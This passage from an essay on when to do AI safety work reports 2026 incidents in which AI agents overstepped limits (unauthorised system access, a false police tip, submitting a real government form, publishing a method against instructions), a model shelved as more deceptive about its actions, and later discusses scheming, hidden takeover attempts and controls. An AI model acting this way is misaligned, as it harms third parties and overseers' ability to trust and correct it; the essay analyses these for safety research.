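OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. It also has teams of its own models attack the training environment, and uses the results as evidence in its safety cases. A central control can cut off a run within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This partly meets Brundage's objection, because somebody now has to make the case for going ahead. But OpenAI still describes safety cases as an aspiration. In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

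OpenAI improved one part of its defences at a time. In July, nobody stopped the agents before they did damage. In September, the alarm worked but the shutdown was slow. By November, the company had a faster shutdown, which takes 35 seconds once someone gives the order. However, most of the September delay came after the reviewer had opened the alert, and a faster shutdown does not help staff decide when to order one.

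OpenAI learned some of this without an accident, which shows that some safety knowledge requires having the technology but not a failure in use. People had long worried that an AI system might escape its restrictions, even if they could not have named the particular gap. When the company set its own models to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Nobody could have done that search decades earlier, because it required capable models.

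### A model held back

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows what people want. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had done.

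The tests caught the problem before customers depended on the model, so it was still fairly easy to control. But the result is evidence against the hope that developers will learn from each system how to make the next one safer. OpenAI had the predecessor to learn from, and the new model was still worse. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily at obstacles. If she is right, correcting one of these faults can make the other worse.

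### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found most of its known incidents by going back through old records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests, and urged other AI companies to search their own records. Anthropic at first looked mainly at security tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It then widened the search to tests that use real websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, and published further cases on 9 October.

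In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes a research model that submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal effects. It has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work.

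The errors were small partly because the police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, since a general defence worked against a danger its designers probably never considered.

The companies were much worse at noticing the harm. Anthropic discovered the false tip of 18 July 72 days later, on 28 September. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and another 30 days to tell the Australian government.

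Such delays matter even when the damage is slight, because developers hope to learn from one model in time to improve the next. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine during a security exercise, which Anthropic disclosed in September. By then Anthropic had newer models and said that many of the behaviours had changed considerably, so part of the lesson was already out of date. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, will independently investigate this incident and the three from July. Collingridge wanted this kind of outside check on a technology's owners.

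Most of these incidents began in training, testing or internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, in which case slow adoption would leave time to learn. But slow adoption does not protect against a model that reaches other people's systems before its release.

### Whether developers will stop

OpenAI has shown that it will stop for days or weeks and accept some loss. In September it said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. But an eleven-day pause is only a mild test of a company's willingness to stop. If a fault took a year to fix, a company that paused for it would fall behind its competitors.

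Collingridge thought competition made technologies harder to control, because rivals focus on getting ahead on one path and stop considering others. Governments can add to the pressure. Condon quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, but its model had sent the false police tip a month before and nobody at the company had noticed.

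The decision also rests largely with people who would lose by stopping. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for a model, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions.

### Entrenchment through deployment

Developers learn something from each release, but each release also entrenches the technology further, as customers build products on it and investors come to expect the revenue. Iterative deployment could therefore bring on the second half of Collingridge's dilemma even though it is meant to solve the first.

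Even a small release can be impossible to take back. During OpenAI's trial, its long-running model posted a new training method on a public site, despite instructions to share its results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone can keep a copy.

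The best reply is that developers can learn a lot before wide release. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model while only some of its own staff were using it, so it could withdraw the model without disrupting any customers. Developers can do most of their observing at that stage, then widen access only as far as they could reverse it without serious disruption. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier, or enough staff to manage without the system.

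Learning as the technology develops works better for a single model than for AI as a whole. A company can replace a faulty model with the previous one, but by now nobody could easily withdraw chatbots. Some harms also appear only when very large numbers of people use a system, or after they have used it for years. A small trial won't reveal those harms, so developers can learn about them only by first letting the system become somewhat entrenched.

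## The case for starting early with work that stays unfinished

Some preparation takes so long, or gains so much from a head start, that people would have to begin it decades before the technology arrives. Those who argue for starting that early don't expect to finish. Training ten researchers today doesn't make anything safe yet, but in ten years those researchers may know enough to act on whatever they then learn.

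In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant existential risk does the most good. Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and his main example was AI. He found one reason to work later and four to work sooner, and concluded that they apply to different kinds of work.

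### Ord's five factors

Ord's reason for working later is *nearsightedness*. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see its shape, its likelihood, or what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another risk was greater, that a different part of AI mattered more, that commercial researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but waiting would have lowered her risk of wasting the decade. Hanson makes much the same point. Ord differs from him because of four factors that favor working earlier.

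*Course setting* means finding out whether a long effort is heading in the right direction, and changing it if not. Suppose a group of charities will spend $10 million a year for twenty years training specialists in one risk, when they should be training generalists. If somebody shows them the mistake after two years, they can redirect $180 million, but after fifteen years they can redirect only $50 million. The same analysis is therefore worth more the earlier someone does it.

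*Self-improvement* covers anything that makes a person or an organisation permanently more capable and needs little upkeep. A student gets more use from a degree at 22 than at 50, because more working years remain. Ord also includes political influence and work that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

*Growth* is work that increases the amount of work other people can do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can yield more, since recruits find further recruits. Ord thought an hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The growth slows once the most easily persuaded people have joined, and a movement that expands too quickly may lose sight of its original values or fall apart.

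*Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Even with more builders, the tenth storey of a skyscraper cannot go up before the ninth. If research has five stages of two years each, it takes ten years, and a team that starts six years before the technology arrives will complete only three stages. Ord was least sure of this factor. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how many sequential stages safety research would need.

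### People and money before specific research

Nearsightedness harms some kinds of work much more than others. A method for making one AI design safe may be useless if engineers choose another, but money, trained people and political influence can go to whatever turns out to matter. Ord therefore advised putting most early effort into capacity building and course setting, and leaving most direct work until the danger was closer.

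Ord also guessed that specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. Together, these guesses make an early hour spent on growth about a hundred times as valuable as one spent on specific research. He had no data for either figure and asked for quantitative models to test them. But even if both guesses overstate the effect several times over, growth would still be the better use of early time.

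He still allowed for some early research. It can show whether a risk is credible, win the respect of academics who might then join in, and give donors and recruits something to support. He valued this research for its effect on direction and growth rather than for its results.

Readers who replied to Ord thought he had still left too little room for early direct work. One argued that a movement needs interesting research to form around if it is to attract people who want to do research rather than just talk about it. The same reader thought trying to solve a concrete problem teaches things that planning can't, a benefit Ord's reasoning mostly leaves out. People may also lose interest, or their movement may disband, before the time comes to do the direct work, and someone with a gift for AI research may be a poor recruiter.

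These objections make a mixture of research and recruitment look better than recruitment alone. They don't show that specific research done thirty years early will solve the problem it was aimed at, so Ord's argument still holds on that point. When the forum that hosts the essay brought it back in January 2026, one reader thought too little had gone into growth in the decade since it was published.

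The more serious difficulty is that a movement has to switch from growth to direct work before the technology arrives. Suppose a movement of ten people grows by 20% a year and plans to switch after twenty years, when it would have about 380 members. If the technology arrives after ten years instead, there will be about 60 members, and they will have done no research. When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among the leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years left, it made sense to leave the research until later. Twelve years afterwards, Ord himself examined how far the advice holds when the date is nearer or less certain.

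### Planning for a date nobody knows

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, Ord argues that people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between an early date and a late one. Well-informed forecasters have disagreed for years, and many are very unsure even of their own forecasts. Ord's median date for *transformative AI* was 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and a hundred years from the time of writing.

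Even people known for early forecasts have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within two years. For AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work, he thought 2028 the likeliest single year, but his median was 2030 and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast up by American presidential terms:

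| When it arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Suppose a group begins a project, such as a licensing body or a research institute with experienced staff, that will be ready in January 2033. The technology arrives first in 28% + 35% = 63% of cases, and the project is ready in time in the other 37%. If the project is valuable only when it is ready in time, its expected value is 37% of what it would be if the technology were certain to arrive later. Even after this large discount, a project that would otherwise be three times as valuable as the best quick alternative is still the better choice.

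Ord applies the same reasoning to his own writing. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and to begin influencing people. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so a book keeps 80% of its value. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI would come too soon, but he is glad he did. He also points to Giving What We Can, a charity he helped launch in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and to the study of AI governance, which was one man's idea when Ord first heard of it ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. These examples are all successes, and the average would be less encouraging if it included institutes that closed after three years and books that nobody read.

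If the technology arrives late, nearsightedness becomes a problem again. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and other companies may lead the industry. The methods may also have changed as much as they did in the nine years before Ord wrote, when language models went from barely existing to dominating the field. Work that depends on who runs which company in 2026 would lose most of its value. Ord concludes that people planning for a late date should avoid tailoring their work to present circumstances.

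He warns officials not to respond to the uncertainty by picking whichever plausible date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for forecasters to agree, since that may not happen until the technology has arrived.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo's numbers are already out of date. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an eleven-week study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main estimates. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed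 came from AI helping to do the research. On those figures, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. Three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The forecasters all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, which they define as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire the human ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

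The second of those milestones is close to the one in Ord's table, so we can use it to redo the calculation. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 35–65%, a project that is ready in January 2033 can be in time in at most 35–65% of cases, even if nothing arrives between then and 2033. In Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, about half of the probability that remained after the current term fell later than January 2033. Applying that half to the new figures gives roughly 18–33%, compared with 37% in March. Ord's five-year book would lose more, keeping well under two thirds of its value and perhaps less than a third.

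Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same study more cautiously. In his AI newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. The study is also hard to check because Anthropic removed non-public information from it, including most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions. The published curve supports the figure of 1.9, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, on which the 2027 forecast heavily depends.

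A larger panel expected a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey taken in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, had a median of 2047. The experts' figures imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, so a project ready in January 2033 would have a more than 80% chance of being in time.

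Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat 90th-percentile professionals at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project asks about systems that a company may keep to itself. The panel also answered before METR's study came out. These differences might explain several years of the gap, but hardly two decades.

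### How earlier forecasts have done

People who predicted earlier dates for AI advances have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress, and AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

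The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd himself predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He says he gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would slow to its pre-2024 pace.

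Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. On four of the five tests it describes, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close to the result. It was almost exact on FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On the fifth, a test of hacking skill, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. The forecasts that were wrong by decades were mostly about distant milestones, for which forecasters had less evidence.

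Test scores are also an imperfect guide to when a technology will arrive. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. A forecaster can greatly underestimate progress on mathematics tests and still be right that firms will take many years to hand over their work. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters in an earlier tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, but the result is still a reason to be wary of anyone's precise date.

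Even careful forecasters often change their forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'* quoted Kokotajlo as saying his forecast was now "around 2030". In April 2026, he moved his median date for fully automated coding up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The sharp move followed in November.

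Forecasters were right to revise their forecasts as evidence came in. But a government that takes six years to set up a licensing body cannot start in January, stop in April and start again in November. People need a rule for slow work that leads to much the same decision under all those forecasts.

### When to begin

One way to find such a rule is to ask what another year's delay would cost. Take a licensing body that needs six years. If people start today it will be ready in six years, and if they wait a year it will be ready in seven. Should the technology arrive later than that, the delay has done no harm and has saved them something. Should it arrive sooner, the public spends up to a year longer exposed to harm that the body would have prevented. So people should begin when:

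chance of arrival within the lead time × loss avoided > cost of starting early

The lead time here includes the year of waiting. The loss avoided is the harm the body would prevent in one year. The downsides of starting early include the interest people give up and the effort they waste on the wrong problems, so nearsightedness counts against starting early.

Suppose a year without the body would cost $1 billion once the technology is here, and starting a year early costs $20 million. Then people should begin as soon as the chance of arrival within the lead time exceeds 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. Kokotajlo's March forecast puts that chance at around 63%, so the expected benefit is about $630 million. Someone who agrees with the expert panel might put it at 5%, for an expected benefit of $50 million, and should begin too. Forecasters whose predicted arrival dates are twenty years apart can therefore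 agree on when to start. They would disagree only if the loss were small or the early work mostly wasted.

The rule also accounts for Hanson's two cases. People should wait when progress is steady and AI is far off, because the chance of arrival within the lead time is close to zero. If a single discovery could bring AI in any year, that chance is about 10% on his figures, and people should begin if the loss is more than about ten times the cost.

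The rule assumes that work finished late still does some good. A licensing body set up two years after a technology arrives can still prevent harm in the third year. But if the danger is a single, irrecoverable failure at the moment of arrival, the six-year project will be too late for a technology that arrives within six years, even if the project starts today. Starting today instead of next year then helps only if the technology arrives in the seventh year. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives a 13% chance of arrival in the whole term after January 2033, or about 3% a year, so in this case the rule should use 3% instead of 63%.

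The loss in such a case would be enormous, so 3% may be plenty. But the change affects which projects look worthwhile. Someone who expects a single unrecoverable failure within two years has little reason to start a six-year project and should look for work that can be ready in one year, while someone who expects gradual harms has good reason to start the six-year project anyway.

### Planning mainly for early arrival

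Some people who accept Ord's wide range of dates for AI's arrival still think most of the work should assume an early one. A critic of *Broad Timelines* argued that an hour of work does more good if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each one matters more. The world will also have changed less, which makes it easier to choose work that fits. Early arrival is more dangerous because everyone is less prepared. People may also think better about events that are close and concrete.

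Work aimed at early arrival can be worth more than work aimed at late arrival, even when early arrival is less likely. Suppose the chance of arrival within five years is 30%, and an hour of work does three times as much good in that case as it does if arrival comes later. An hour aimed at the early case is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and an hour aimed at the late case is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

The critic adds that preparing for an early date helps more if the technology arrives late than preparing for a late date helps if it arrives early. A tool that catches current AI agents breaking their instructions may well help with agents in 2035, whereas a ten-year training programme will not help in 2028. This seems right for tools and tests, as long as later systems resemble present ones, but it is less clear for political work, which depends on who holds office.

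Ord agrees that governments and universities should prepare more for early arrival, but he thinks people already working on AI safety strongly favor such preparation and may now be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. If early work is worth three times as much mainly because few people do it, the advantage shrinks as more people join, and eventually the next person would do more good on a project for 2035. The critic could therefore be right about where most of the work should go and still be wrong about where one more person should go. The critic also concedes that work to improve an already good future, rather than to avoid disaster, might have more effect if AI comes late.

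The November forecasts strengthen the case for early planning because they raise the estimated chance of early arrival. If there is a 50% chance that the technology arrives within the planning period, an hour spent preparing for early arrival is the better choice even if it would do only slightly more good in that case than an hour spent preparing for later arrival would do if the technology came later.

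### Waiting for a signal

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people will get no clear and timely sign to begin serious preparation. If they could expect one, starting early would matter less, because they could do a little preparation and wait for the sign before doing the rest.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Only 38% of groups of three reported it, and when two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real student reported it 10% of the time. Each person sees the others sitting calmly and does not want to look foolish. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People leave when it rings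 because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about getting up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any clear signal will tell people when to act on AGI. Important inventions often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to experts and sometimes to the inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Researchers judge how close a goal is partly by how hard their work feels with the tools they have, and that work may keep feeling hard until shortly before somebody succeeds. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky says that people can either act without a signal or not act "until it's too late to help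 much, in the best case".

Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, and two examples can't show how often inventors are surprised. One early reader of the essay objected that AI had the opposite history, because people had been predicting it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. But a long run of false predictions also makes a true one harder to recognise, so this objection partly supports Yudkowsky.

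Later events mostly fit his claim that nobody would agree on a threshold. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of them, and none persuaded most people that AGI was close.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the comparison in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, since people often ignore them. She also thinks groups can respond to a danger without a single agreed signal, because evidence can build up gradually and persuade a few people at a time. She calls people *groupstruck* when the calm of those around them keeps them from reacting. She suggests that they can overcome this without an alarm by asking what they would do if they were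 alone, voicing worries that feel slightly embarrassing, and not laughing at other people's worries.

METR's study is the closest thing so far to a test of the dispute. It led several well-known forecasters to change their forecasts within days, which counts in Grace's favour, because it was a long technical document that nobody had agreed beforehand to treat as an alarm. The reaction was also partly social, as Yudkowsky described. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace in public and that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, but forecasters seem to have waited for an outside organisation to say it.

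But a signal is useful for preparation only if it comes earlier than the lead time. If the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is right, METR's study gave two to fourteen months' warning of a superhuman AI researcher. That is long enough to write a test or improve a monitor, but work on a licensing body that takes six years to set up would have had to begin around 2021, when Grace was writing and most experts thought AGI was decades away. Lifland and colleagues say that the companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

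## The case for finishing safety work before building

Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they expect companies to automate AI research before anyone knows how to align the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have a reason to stop that does not depend on the date. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot make a superintelligence safe by building one and correcting its faults, because the first serious fault would kill everyone. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

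1. A system that could overpower humanity has to be safe the first time it is able to do so.
2. Tests on weaker systems cannot confirm that it will be, because conditions change at exactly that point.
3. If it turns out to be unsafe, nobody survives to learn from the mistake.
4. Developers must therefore finish the work that makes it safe before they build it.

Most preparation falls outside this argument. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can correct it after people complain, and a government can amend a bad licensing rule. Someone could leave nearly all such work until the systems exist and still think this one kind of failure requires complete readiness.

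### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period before any AI can kill everyone or resist being changed, and the period after at least one could if it preferred to. Developers can run as many experiments as they like in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

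They compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers might try to get around this problem by fooling a weak AI into thinking that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from the one that matters, which will see a real opportunity and understand it in detail. Developers could also use a theory of how AI systems think to predict what a stronger one would do, but nobody would have tested the theory in those conditions, and the system may have changed a good deal on the way to superintelligence. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem,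 because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

But a change in conditions does not always matter. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, one reader pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The story about Bob is persuasive because we know that some people behave well only while others can punish them. If Bob does not want to rule, the trial in the town gives the right answer. So the second premise shows that tests cannot prove a superintelligence safe. To show that one that passes them is probably dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments about how training shapes what an AI wants.

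Their other comparison is with Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions in a huge range of cases but fails near the speed of light. They imagine that, before Newton, aliens offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery at close to light speed, and threatened to destroy the planet if the delivery failed. Once scientists had Newton's laws, they would have had a great deal of evidence that they were ready. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of them.

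Newton's laws become less accurate gradually, however, as speed increases. At 1% of the speed of light, an object's momentum exceeds Newton's figure by about 0.005%. At 10% the gap is about 0.5%, and at 90% the momentum is about 2.3 times what Newton's formula gives. Engineers who could safely fly probes at a tenth, a fifth and then half the speed of light would see the error grow and stop trusting the formula. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares if developers have to go from slow probes straight to the delivery, but it supports people who want to learn as they go if developers can test at the speeds in between.

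### Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air

Physicists once had to ask, before running an experiment, whether it might kill everyone. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Edward Teller raised the question at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. An atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely.

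In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss, so the three men compared the two at every temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A factor below 1 would have meant that the air might burn. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every sufficiently energetic collision caused fusion with a high energy yield. Even so, the safety factor never fell below 1.6, according to *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a detailed account of the report. At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times faster than the gains.

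The margin of 1.6 applied only at temperatures of billions of degrees, which a bomb would have to produce throughout a ball of air 57 metres in radius. The first bomb reached millions of degrees, and only at its centre. It released about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed.

The physicists could answer the question without a trial because they had well-tested laws for radiation and for the repulsion between nuclei. They lacked one number, but could use an upper limit set by the size of the nucleus. They also didn't have to account for strategic behavior, because nitrogen has no goals.

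Supporters of finishing first treat this as a model. MinibearRex's *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* summarises a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky praised the LA-602 report as a serious assessment of the danger, and contrasted it with a particle collider's later safety review, which he considered public relations. Others draw the opposite lesson. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently cited the episode as a case of scientists who thought they might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway.

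Zhao overstates the doubt, but the work was less complete than its admirers suggest. The first test was in July 1945, a year before the report. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later recalled that he and Robert Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody had data on the relevant fusion rates at the time of the test. Scientists at Oak Ridge measured them only in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was even less likely than assumed in the report. The report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and some other form of burning remained a distant possibility.

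So the physicists had sound theory and a large safety margin, but they went ahead before they had finished checking. AI developers have no comparable calculation. To make one, they would need to know which quantity determines whether a system turns against people, and to have an upper limit on it that holds even for systems nobody has built.

### Whether early failures will be survivable

Barak accepts that AI systems may one day be so deeply built into the economy that they could cause human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. He doubts that this would be the first sign of trouble. He expects many generations of AI systems, starting with tasks that take minutes, moving on to tasks that take days or months, and perhaps serving as a real mayor long before anyone could make one a dictator. If alignment is failing, he expects people to see failures that grow with each generation.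 If disaster does come, he says, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

He adds that many copies of each model will be running, at several companies. Suppose that 100 copies each misbehave once and that people have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a strong reason to expect warnings if the copies act independently, but if they all have the same reason to wait, none of them misbehaves and people get no warning.

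Yudkowsky replied to Barak that a smooth transition between the two periods does not help, because developers still have to apply what they learned from survivable failures to a failure that kills the observer. Another reader gave an example of how gradual progress could produce a sudden change. Suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it estimates the chance at 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and tries on the 23rd. A very careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, and the company would learn that the system was dangerous only by running an 18% risk of losing control.

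Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Barak that people can probably study *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims, before it becomes fatal, but he thinks this could easily go badly. Researchers can study only the schemers they catch, which may differ from those clever enough to escape notice. Developers may also be in a great hurry and have few capable systems to compare.

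Even if the first dangerous system caused no irrecoverable failure, developers would soon build a stronger one that might. If each new generation has a 1% chance of causing such a failure, the chance of getting through 50 generations without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But if developers learn enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, the total risk stays below 2% however many generations they build. The total risk therefore depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become dangerous, and the argument about first attempts cannot show whether they will.

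Speed matters for the same reason. A reader of MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if AI stayed close to human level for three years before becoming clearly superintelligent. That is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can accept much of the argument for caution and still disagree about the odds.

Barak's view seems the more plausible account of what people will see as systems become more powerful, at least while those systems are bad at hiding their faults. But at some point developers will still have to trust a system powerful enough to defeat them, and they will have only weaker systems to judge it by.

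### What would count as evidence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. A reader's reply in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* partly supports their complaint. The reader suggests that AIs may not try to escape or take over unless they know they can. That may be true, and if it is, bad behaviour today would still be evidence of danger, but good behaviour would be only weak evidence of safety, so developers could not earn trust by testing behaviour alone.

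When Barak asked what results from current AI would change his critics' minds, one reader named two. The first was a near-zero failure rate on safety tests within a model's abilities, with no lies in its reasoning and no deleted files. The second was a complete human understanding of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. The reader said that neither would probably change their overall view, but both would shift their expectations.

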